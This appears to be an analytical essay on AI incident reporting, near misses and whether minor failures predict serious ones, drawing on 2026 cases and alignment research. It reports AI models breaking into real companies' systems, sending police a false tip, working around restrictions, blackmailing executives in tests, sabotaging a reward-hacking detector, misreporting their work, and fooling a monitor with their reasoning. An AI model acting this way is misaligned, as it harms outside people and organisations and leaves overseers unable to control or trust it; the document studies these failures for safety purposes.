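The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. It would count if a worker cut the power to a robot that was moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detected the fault and shut itself down. Editors file general hazards separately, as "issues". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents,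 Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes the backlog of reports that had built up because they didn't meet the criteria for incidents.

This rule is reasonable for a record of harm, but it excludes many accident precursors. It would usually leave out an AI failure that a built-in safeguard contained, as the emergency generators did at Duane Arnold.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically searches news in many languages for AI incidents and hazards. The OECD says the monitor had about 18,935 entries by November 2026. An event counts as an incident only if harm occurred, and anything that could plausibly lead to harm is a "hazard". Near misses are therefore grouped with much vaguer dangers. For example, one of the monitor's AI-generated labels classes the development and funding of AI-enabled weapons as a hazard.

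A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository, accepts submissions from the public. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the repository's definition of an incident, which covers sudden events that become public and cause or could cause harm. Near misses can qualify, but only if they become public.

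*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its definition of an AI incident, but reports that there was no agreed definition as of July 2025. Even where near misses qualify, few seem to be recorded. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, an older set of labels for about 100 incidents, classifies 41 as having caused harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. Near misses should normally outnumber accidents, so their scarcity here probably means that most never reach the news.

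Companies can see more than journalists, but they also miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38% of the incidents. So none of these collections has a known level of harm above which it is complete.

### From 149 incidents to 362

The AI Incident Database is the main source for the yearly incident totals in Stanford's AI Index. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) reports that the index counted 149 incidents in 2023 and 233 in 2024. The index counted 362 in 2025. The total rose by about 55% in each of the last two years. These figures can change because editors keep adding incidents from earlier years.

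No complete total for 2026 exists yet, but the database numbers its entries, so the pace of additions is visible.

| Period | Entries added |
|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | About 210 |

The first two figures come from the AI Incident Database's quarterly summaries, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) and its winter edition (Atherton, 2026). The last is based on the highest entry number on the database's front page. Additions to the database rose from about 34 a month in autumn 2025 to about 60 a month a year later.

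These dates show when entries were added, which can be years after the harm. One entry added in mid-2026 concerns the 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake, when Google's Android alert system reportedly underestimated the shaking and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. At least 15 of the 148 entries added from May to July concern Kosovo. The summer *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) explains that reports of AI-generated election videos had prompted a search through older local coverage. The entries make the database more complete, but they don't show that AI suddenly became more dangerous in Kosovo.

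The OECD monitor also shows a rise, with a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month. But the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The falling share doesn't show that AI became safer either, because the amount of AI news doesn't measure how much people use AI.

Three things can raise a yearly total:

$$\text{reported incidents} = \text{amount of use} \times \text{incidents per use} \times \text{share reported}.$$

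From 2023 to 2025 the total grew by a factor of 2.43. If use doubled and the share of incidents reported rose by about a fifth, incidents per use stayed the same. If use tripled and the share reported didn't change, incidents per use fell by about 19%. If neither changed, incidents per use rose by a factor of 2.43. The totals alone don't show which of these happened.

A survey in the AI Index asked organisations about AI incidents directly, so its figures depend less on news coverage. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations said they had experienced incidents. Among those that had, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The rise could mean that their AI systems failed more often, or only that the organisations used them more.

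### Where someone counts the miles

Self-driving cars are one of the few AI systems for which the amount of use is known. California requires companies testing them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these figures to test whether methods for tracking epidemics would work on the AI Incident Database.

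From December 2020 to November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents with autonomous vehicles, and companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles in California. That is 1.67 incidents per million miles, but some of the incidents happened outside California, where the study didn't count miles. The monthly rate appeared to fall, but the trend had a p-value of 0.27, so it could easily be chance.

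Abraham and colleagues then checked the database against the mandatory collision reports. From 2019 to early 2025, the database never had more than four incidents in a month, while California had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12. Allowing for late news coverage raised it to 0.20 at best, which was still not statistically significant.

The two records even moved in opposite directions after a serious accident. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions, which had been running at six to eight a month, dropped to almost none, but incidents in the database increased over the following months. Abraham and colleagues attribute the increase to media coverage. Someone relying on the database might have concluded that the danger was growing while most of the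 cars involved were off the road.

The study mainly aimed to sort each type of AI harm into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". When Abraham and colleagues applied the same rules to both records, the two records gave the same phase in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. They concluded that experts should decide the phase, using the database as one source. As a demonstration, they read the reports and picked out Waymo's first Californian incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023 as turning points. These choices are sensible, but the researchers made them knowing what happened next. A better test would be to ask experts to choose the phase as each month's reports arrived.

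For most kinds of AI, nobody publishes a measure of use comparable to miles driven. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues instead used the number of stars that programmers had given eight popular deepfake programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Deepfake incidents averaged 13.2 a month from February to September 2025, the highest level in the record. But the number of stars had also increased, and after adjusting for this, the risk was close to its long-run average. Stars measure programmers' interest, not the number of deepfakes people make, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the risk had returned to normal.

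Even a good measure of use wouldn't make the rate stable. Seismologists can use decades of records because a fault changes little in that time. The autonomous vehicles in the study drove roughly a hundred times as far at the end of the record as at the beginning, and companies changed the software along the way. An average over the whole period may not describe the cars now on the road.

### How serious were the 75 incidents?

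Abraham and colleagues also looked at severity, using 75 vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025.

| Severity | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 33 | 44% |
| Minor | 39 | 52% |
| Substantial | 3 | 4% |
| Severe | 0 | 0% |

Three of the 75 incidents, or 4%, were labelled substantial. Even if the labels are right and the incidents are a fair sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 11%. A count of three would be unlikely if the true share were outside that range.

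The absence of severe incidents is also weak evidence of safety. If 4% of incidents were severe, a sample of 75 would still have about a 5% chance of including none. At that rate, 362 incidents a year would include about 14 severe ones. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 incidents with no severe ones among them.

The labels are a bigger problem than the sample size. The set includes crashes known to have killed people, such as the Tesla Autopilot crash of May 2016 and the Uber crash of March 2018, but none is labeled "severe". Abraham and colleagues took the labels from a field that rates impact on national security. They suspect this field reflects regulatory or social impact more than physical harm. Only one of the three "substantial" incidents is a collision, in which the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. Of the other two, one involved the navigation app Waze during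 a wildfire, and the other concerned allegations that Tesla had misrepresented what its driver-assistance software could do.

Under the older *CSETv0* labels, an incident is "severe" if it kills a small number of people or almost does, so the Uber crash would get the same label as a crash that almost killed someone. An earthquake's magnitude measures its actual size, whereas this scale also counts harm that almost happened. That may be useful for judging danger, but it makes the scale unsuitable for measuring how much harm occurred.

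The trend tests are no clearer. A simple regression showed no significant change in the number of incidents (p = 0.78), while a model designed for counts showed the expected number rising by about 44% every three years (p = 0.007). Abraham and colleagues warn that the two results are not directly comparable. They also weighted each incident 1, 3, 10 or 50 by severity, and the weighted total rose slightly (p = 0.08). They suggest that incidents may be becoming more serious. But rating the 2016 and 2018 deaths as severe would have added nearly 100 points to the early part of the record, weakening or reversing the rise.

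### Why there is no Gutenberg–Richter law for AI incidents

A size law would let researchers estimate the frequency of disasters from the frequency of minor incidents. To fit one, they need a scale with known intervals. Earthquake magnitude is such a scale, but nobody has measured how much worse a "substantial" incident is than a "minor" one. The weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50 are a choice, and different weights would give a different slope.

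Some of the smallest incidents also seem to be missing. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, the lowest category should have the most incidents, but the set has more minor incidents than negligible ones. Seismologists see the same shortage among earthquakes too small for their network to detect reliably, and they leave those earthquakes out of the fit. Leaving out the negligible incidents here would leave only two categories with any incidents, and the fit could not test the law because a straight line can pass through any two points.

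Extending that line to more severe incidents would give a very uncertain estimate. Of the 42 incidents rated minor or worse, three were substantial, so the true share could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 20%. If each further step up the scale reduced the number by the same factor, the share of incidents two steps above "minor" would be between about 1 in 4,400 and 1 in 25. Even this range assumes that disasters come from the same process as minor incidents, and many uses of Heinrich's triangle wrongly made the same assumption.

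More consistent labels would help. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared how eight language models and two expert reviewers classified incidents. But even a label with perfect agreement would not measure an incident's size.

### Does one incident lead to another?

ETAS is a Hawkes process, a type of model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later ones. Abraham and colleagues considered fitting a Hawkes process to AI incidents but decided that they had too little data. Their vehicle record covers 128 months, 57% of which have no incidents. They list Hawkes models as future work.

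Their monthly counts give a rough indication of whether incidents cluster. If incidents were independent and came at a constant average rate, the variance of the counts would be about equal to their mean. The actual variance was 1.2 times the mean, close to what chance would produce. The study also gives a variance of 12 to 14 times the mean, apparently because that calculation counted monthly news reports rather than incidents. A single crash can lead to dozens of articles, so clusters of reports are poor evidence that incidents cluster.

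Even clear clusters wouldn't prove triggering. If a company releases a faulty update to millions of users, many similar incidents may follow without any of them causing another. The AI Incident Database uses the term "variants" for incidents that involve the same system and have similar causes and harms. A model that didn't account for their common cause would count them as triggered incidents, just as ETAS overestimates triggering when its background earthquakes are set to be equally likely everywhere.

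Serious AI incidents can also make later ones less likely, whereas a large earthquake is followed by more earthquakes. Uber, for example, suspended its self-driving tests within nine days of the 2018 death. Abraham and colleagues examined 17 crashes, policy changes and company decisions that might have affected the number of vehicle incidents, and found no statistically significant change after any of them. They had expected the count to rise after nine of the 17, but it rose after only three and fell after four. No company can suspend deepfake software as Uber suspended its tests, because anonymous users have copies of it. A single law describing all AI incidents would have to account for both technologies that a company can suspend and those that none can.

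### What the reporting laws would add

Mandatory reporting could reveal serious incidents that never reach the news. The EU AI Act's reporting rules cover deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues give deadlines of two days for the infrastructure cases, 10 for a death and 15 for the rest. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds detail for the most capable models, including incident reporting for companies that sign it. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists the code's main areas of concern as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

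California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most advanced models. They must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, for which Gomez and colleagues give thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage
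- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Only the deception clause clearly covers events before any harm, and it excludes tests designed to provoke deception. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition.

These laws leave out most minor events. A developer that discovered the theft of a model's weights would not have to report it as a critical safety incident unless it led to death or injury. If an employee stopped an AI agent just before it deleted a hospital's records, the event would probably not meet the EU definition, because no serious harm occurred. A catalogue of incidents reported under these laws would be like an earthquake catalogue with a very high minimum magnitude.

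Reporting laws would let regulators count disasters, but not recognise their precursors. By investigating the reported disasters, regulators could learn what share of them followed minor incidents. They couldn't work out how likely a minor incident is to lead to disaster, because the laws wouldn't show how many similar minor incidents had led to nothing.

### Proposals for counting what almost happened

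Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI. Abraham and colleagues suggest extending the EU's reporting duty to all types of incident, with deadlines from 24 hours to 15 days depending on severity. They also propose legal protection or credit with regulators for companies that voluntarily report near misses. Without such incentives, companies have good reason to keep quiet about a failure nobody else noticed.

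Gomez and colleagues propose criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. Some events, such as the theft of model weights or an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon, would trigger an immediate response even if no harm had occurred. Under another criterion, minor incidents with the same root cause would be judged together. A near miss would lead to a lower-level alert if it revealed a failure that could affect other systems or countries.

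Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents and variations of them. Five called for escalation, two called for an alert, and three needed no international response. One of those three was an alleged ricin plot that they describe as a near miss, so a near miss won't always lead to an alert, even though there is a criterion for near misses. The test also can't show how often the criteria would raise a false alarm, because the incidents were chosen to cover known areas of high risk. Running the criteria on every database entry from an ordinary month would give a better idea of the false alarm rate.

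Any new system would also have to decide what counts as one incident. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite. A database could record this as one incident or as thousands, and the choice could change a yearly total far more than a real change in safety would.

For harms that go on continuously, Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from banks, which track fraud losses and act when they exceed a set limit. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. An unusual rise in that share could be a useful signal, whereas an alert triggered by the existence of such users would never stop. To detect a rise, companies would have to use the same definitions and publish the share regularly.

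Near-miss reporting would have a similar problem at first. The number of reports would probably jump in the first year because companies had begun to send them in. Regulators would need several years of reports under the same rules, along with figures on how much AI was being used, before they could tell whether near misses were becoming more common.

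## Judging whether a minor AI failure points to a serious one

Someone who has just seen an AI system fail can't wait several years for comparable reports, but they can examine the failure itself, as Bert Dunn did after the valve stuck at Davis-Besse, and ask what would have happened in slightly worse circumstances. Unlike seismologists, AI developers can often return a model to the moment before a failure and rerun it many times, which gives a rough estimate of how likely each outcome was.

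### Two kinds of link

A small failure may help cause a large one, as in the cascade hypothesis for earthquakes. In a 2026 incident, an AI model used login details leaked from one computer to get into a security company's database. A small failure may also contribute to later ones more slowly, through training data. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic found that its Claude models resorted to blackmail in some tests. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company blames internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. If that is right, published stories about AI misbehaviour could make later models slightly more likely to misbehave.

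Alternatively, the minor failure and the serious one may come from the same defect, much as slow slip might produce both a foreshock and a mainshock. For example, in four separate runs, one Claude model mistook the same real company for the fictional target of an exercise and attacked it.

The two links call for different responses. If the first failure can cause the second, cleaning up after it helps, for instance by cancelling the stolen passwords. If a defect causes both, the clean-up leaves the danger unchanged, because another copy of the system could fail somewhere else without any contact with the first. Four questions help to test for a shared defect before anything worse happens:

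- Is the cause known? If developers can turn the failure on and off by changing one thing, they can look for that thing in other systems.
- Would the cause still operate in a more capable system, or one with wider access? A model that makes spelling mistakes will probably make fewer as it improves. A model that ignores restrictions to finish a task may do more damage as it improves, because it can get past more of them.
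- Did a safeguard limit the harm, or did luck? A safeguard will probably work again.
- Does the failure return after a fix?

Testing whether a fix worked can take many runs. If a failure occurs in 2% of runs, there is about a 13% chance of seeing 100 clean runs in a row even if the fix did nothing. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 150 clean runs, or about 150,000 if the failure occurs once in 50,000 runs.

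A fix may also work only in the situation that prompted it. In one of the 2025 blackmail scenarios, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96% of runs. According to Gulf News, Anthropic says it has completely removed the behaviour from newer models. A later post on Anthropic's alignment blog acknowledges the progress on the original tests but describes new simulated failures, such as altering records and hiding a change to a program. The fix's success in the original tests doesn't show whether these failures share a cause with the blackmail.

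### What limited the harm in 2026

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems. All four happened during tests of the models' hacking skills, in which a model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target's computer. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on released products.

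A fifth, milder incident involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model whose task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

| Model | What it did | What limited the harm |
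|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed | The public software library removed the package in less than an hour |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target, and read and changed user records | The company's system stopped responding |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | The model recognised that the target was real and stopped |
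| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system and read one person's information | The session reached its length limit |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Sent police a false tip | The website marked the tip as spam |

Only the internal research model stopped because of its own judgement. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's first account, from July, in which the company called stopping at a real target without a prompt "the behavior we most want to see". Anthropic's researchers later reran the model from the point where it had backed away, and it backed away again in only about 5.5% of the new runs. The original outcome was therefore mostly luck, which nobody could have learned from that run alone.

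The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, then rightly tried to abandon the task, but another setup error prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times during the session, which is why Anthropic considers this the least worrying of the four break-ins.

Anthropic also checked whether safeguards missing from these tests would have helped. The filters on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A separate monitor, which reviews a model's activity afterwards, would have caught the Opus 4.7 attack but flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated, and the monitor, itself an AI model, treated this as true. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about 50% of the actions. The monitor was therefore not an independent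 safeguard, because it relied on the model's faulty reasoning.

The false tip was much less serious, but nobody noticed it for weeks. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found it in its own logs on 28 September. Fortune reports that the police learned of it only when the company told them on 7 October. The spam filter was a safeguard against junk messages, but it offers little reassurance because the next form might have a weaker filter or none.

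### A setup error or a lasting tendency

One reading of the break-ins is that they were accidents of network security. The Next Web's account, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, says, "The cause was not a model deciding to break out." In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos also sees a failure of containment, and he thinks that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. Anthropic said in July that the incidents were closer to operational failures.

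By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It now thinks the models also have two lasting tendencies. One is "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also regretted making strong claims about what the models believed based on what the models had written.

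The evidence for the second reading comes mainly from reruns in which researchers changed what the model saw. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, it more often acknowledged that people might be harmed but took much the same actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model that had not seen the earlier part of the session. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real, so the model could interpret the evidence correctly when no task depended on the answer.

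Opus 4.7, by contrast, wrote that the company was real but assumed that it had permission to attack. In reruns it took some action against the company about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business was years old left the rate about the same, at 67%. A notice forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and most of the remaining actions involved only reading. A direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. These results are the closest the incidents come to a known cause, and they suggest the simple precaution of stating what the model may attack, which none of the original instructions did.

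The two readings are compatible, because the chance of harm has two parts:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{access}) \times P(\text{harmful action} \mid \text{access}).$$

Suppose a test environment leaks, giving the model internet access by mistake, in 1 run out of 10,000, and the model does harm in 20% of those runs. Harm then occurs in 1 run out of 50,000. Making leaks a hundred times rarer reduces this to 1 in 5 million. But a model that people use to browse the web always has internet access, so the better test environment doesn't protect them. Their safety depends on how often the model does harm when it has access, and on the product's own safeguards.

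An evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, comes close to isolating that second factor. The institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, so there was no setup error to blame. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) adds that two of the 19 unsanctioned actions the institute recorded came from an OpenAI model. The tendency may therefore not be limited to Claude.

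That rate of about 1 in 5 is far higher than Anthropic's. In July Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and six of them, or about 1 in 23,500, belonged to the three incidents it found. But most of those runs probably never gave the model both an open connection and a reason to use it. Including them makes the behaviour look rare but doesn't show what a model does when it has the opportunity.

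Neither figure covers ordinary use. In September Anthropic thought the behaviour was unlikely unless someone had asked the model to hack something. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of milder case: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a restriction on data, and evading limits on a tool for fetching web pages. A Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), notes that the cases described in detail arose during tasks unrelated to attacks, such as searching the web and filling in forms.

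Anthropic calls most of these cases "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. The cases had minimal impact, and Anthropic considers them much less severe than the break-ins, so they don't refute its September judgement. They do show that a milder, related tendency appears in everyday tasks. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but recognises that people give models ambiguous tasks every day.

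The false tip fits the first reading better than the other incidents do. The model faced no obstacle, and developers had instructed it to carry out tasks on random live websites. A well-behaved model should still have recognised that it must not make a false statement to the police.

### Did the fixes work?

Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, but it found that a likely contributor was leaving out training exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with such exercises and one without. Employees found the version without them more usable, and the company released it, which it now considers a mistake. In a later comparison, researchers gave a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 a broader set of these exercises. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, fell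 from about 5.2 to 2.8. The finished Mythos 5, which started from the same half-trained copy, scored 4.1.

In simulated versions of the incidents, the fix made the failure less common in two newer models but did not eliminate it. In one scenario, where the only solution lay outside the permitted area, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In coding tasks that a model could not finish without crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

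The models also ranked differently in the two tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, had the highest rate in the coding tasks, at 70%, but only 27% in the first scenario. How recklessly a model behaves depends on the situation in which it is tested.

These percentages may be too high. The simulations used an automated opponent that tried to provoke bad behaviour, and the newer models took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the situation was fake. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a similar problem at OpenAI, where all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results, and naming the wrong purpose made them worse. The comparison between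 old and new models is therefore more trustworthy than any single rate.

### When a narrow fault comes with a broad one

Developers have more reason to worry about a small fault in a model because it can come with broader ones, as Betley, Tan and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws without mentioning them. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

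A control experiment trained a model on the same kind of flawed code, but in these examples the user requested it for a computer security class. This training produced no broad misbehaviour. Someone looking only at the code would have seen the same fault in both models, although only one of them was hostile.

In another version, the training examples contained flawed code only when the request included a particular marker. The resulting model gave harmful answers when the marker was present and almost never otherwise, so ordinary testing would have missed the problem.

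Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, examined reward hacking, a fault that arises in normal training when a model gets a high score by cheating, for example by making a program quit before its tests can fail. Researchers gave a model documents that described such tricks, then trained it on real coding tasks where the tricks worked. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though no one had trained it to do any of these. When asked to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the tool about 12% of the time.

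Standard safety training made this model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks worked better. It still cheated, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. As with the security class, how strongly the small fault pointed to broader misbehaviour depended on the context in which the model had learned it.

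The September report extends this result. Researchers simulated a simplified version of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that they had deliberately trained to reward hack carried out the attack in 38% of runs. None of eight production models did so in any run. But one of the eight, Mythos 5, had already broken into real systems in a different test, so a clean result in one scenario is weak evidence about how a model will behave in another.

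The effect varies widely across other studies. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models far smaller than GPT-4o on bad medical advice, and got harmful answers up to 40% of the time. Dickson (2025) trained nine openly available models on insecure code and got harmful answers 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% before the training. Researchers at OpenAI reversed the damage with a few hundred good examples.

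All these studies create a narrow fault and then look for a broad one. A developer who has found a small fault and wants to judge whether it signals a broader one needs to know how often the same small fault appears in otherwise sound models. The control experiments suggest that this can happen often. Developers with access to the model's training can still check how it learned the fault.

Anthropic's training records allow a more direct comparison. Its researchers counted mild cases of biased reasoning during training, such as a model arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules. They also scored the models on scenarios designed to provoke severe cases.

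| Model | Training episodes with mild biased reasoning, late in training | Average score in the severe scenarios (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 2.0% | About 4 |
| Mythos Preview | 2.1% | 2.4 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 1.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 2.6% | Between 4.5 and 6 |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 1.7 |

The scores don't get worse down the table, although they should if mild cases predicted severe ones. Mythos 5, the model behind the worst incident, had the lowest rate of mild cases. The training tasks differed between models, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, and five models are very few. Still, Anthropic learned little about which model would commit a serious failure by counting minor failures of a broad type, and safety managers had the same disappointment with Heinrich's triangle.

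### The dispute over warning shots

In debates about AI, a "warning shot" is a failure serious enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from. Anthropic called the incidents "valuable warning shots" in its September report. People disagree about whether such events will lead anyone to act.

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no agreed alarm would precede human-level AI and that the evidence would stay open to dispute until the end. He drew on a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in forms. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two others who had secretly been told to ignore it. Yudkowsky concluded that the main use of a fire alarm is to let everyone know that everyone else knows, so that nobody feels foolish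 for leaving. Small AI failures are open to the same kind of dispute, since each one has an innocent explanation.

The companies' reactions in August 2026 fit this argument. OpenAI announced a pause in some of its work days after Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems within the previous few months, but the companies drew different conclusions.

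A later and more pessimistic argument is that clear signs have already appeared and people have dismissed them. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, made a version of this argument in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). The Covid-19 pandemic killed millions of people, and governments still did not agree to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Soares saw little reason to expect a better response to an AI disaster, where coordination would be harder.

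The events of 2026 only partly support this. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve security, held back certain larger runs for longer, and restarted the largest on 28 August under stricter requirements. Anthropic described new monitors and other changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that both companies had paused some work but neither was stopping. Whether these responses amount to dismissing a warning depends on what the incidents were evidence of. If current training can fix the defects, as Anthropic believes it can in these cases, a short pause and a repair are proportionate. If the defects are early signs of something that will be harder to fix in more powerful models, repairing each one and carrying on could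 become another case of the normalisation of deviance.

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argues against waiting for disasters to persuade people. Even if a disaster would persuade them, there are good reasons not to wait for one. People would be hurt, and nobody can choose how large the first disaster will be. People can also draw the wrong lesson from an event if nobody has explained the danger beforehand. After a break-in, for example, a company may only buy better firewalls.

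One alternative is to decide on the response before the event. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky describes a developer promising that if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, the developer will delay or restrict it until specific protections are in place. Japan's earthquake advisories work similarly, so no official has to argue that a particular earthquake feels different.

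A rule for AI failures could be based on the four questions. For instance, a developer could commit to halting a model's training if the model harms an outside system and the developer can't reproduce the cause within a month. The people writing the rule wouldn't yet know which product it would delay, so they would have less reason to look for an innocent explanation.

Setting the threshold would be difficult. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe attempts to evade monitoring in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. A rule that halted work after any such attempt would have halted it about 170 times. With a very high threshold, work might not stop until there was a disaster. Rules also cover only the failures that someone has imagined. Anthropic says that before the incidents it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of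 simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. A company that sets its own threshold can also move it later.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company said the model fell slightly short on safety. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala), the model did worse than its predecessor in two tests, of whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it accurately reported what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help.

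These failures were minor in that they happened in internal tests. But they are worrying on the second question, because a model that exceeds its authority and misreports what it has done becomes more dangerous as people leave it to work alone, and the new model's main selling point was that it could work alone.

But nobody will find out whether the failures were a foreshock, because the company acted before a disaster could confirm it. The absence of a disaster therefore doesn't show whether the company was right to act. It may have been wrong, since Hsu and Arnesen found that OpenAI's safety tests can make models look worse than they are in use.

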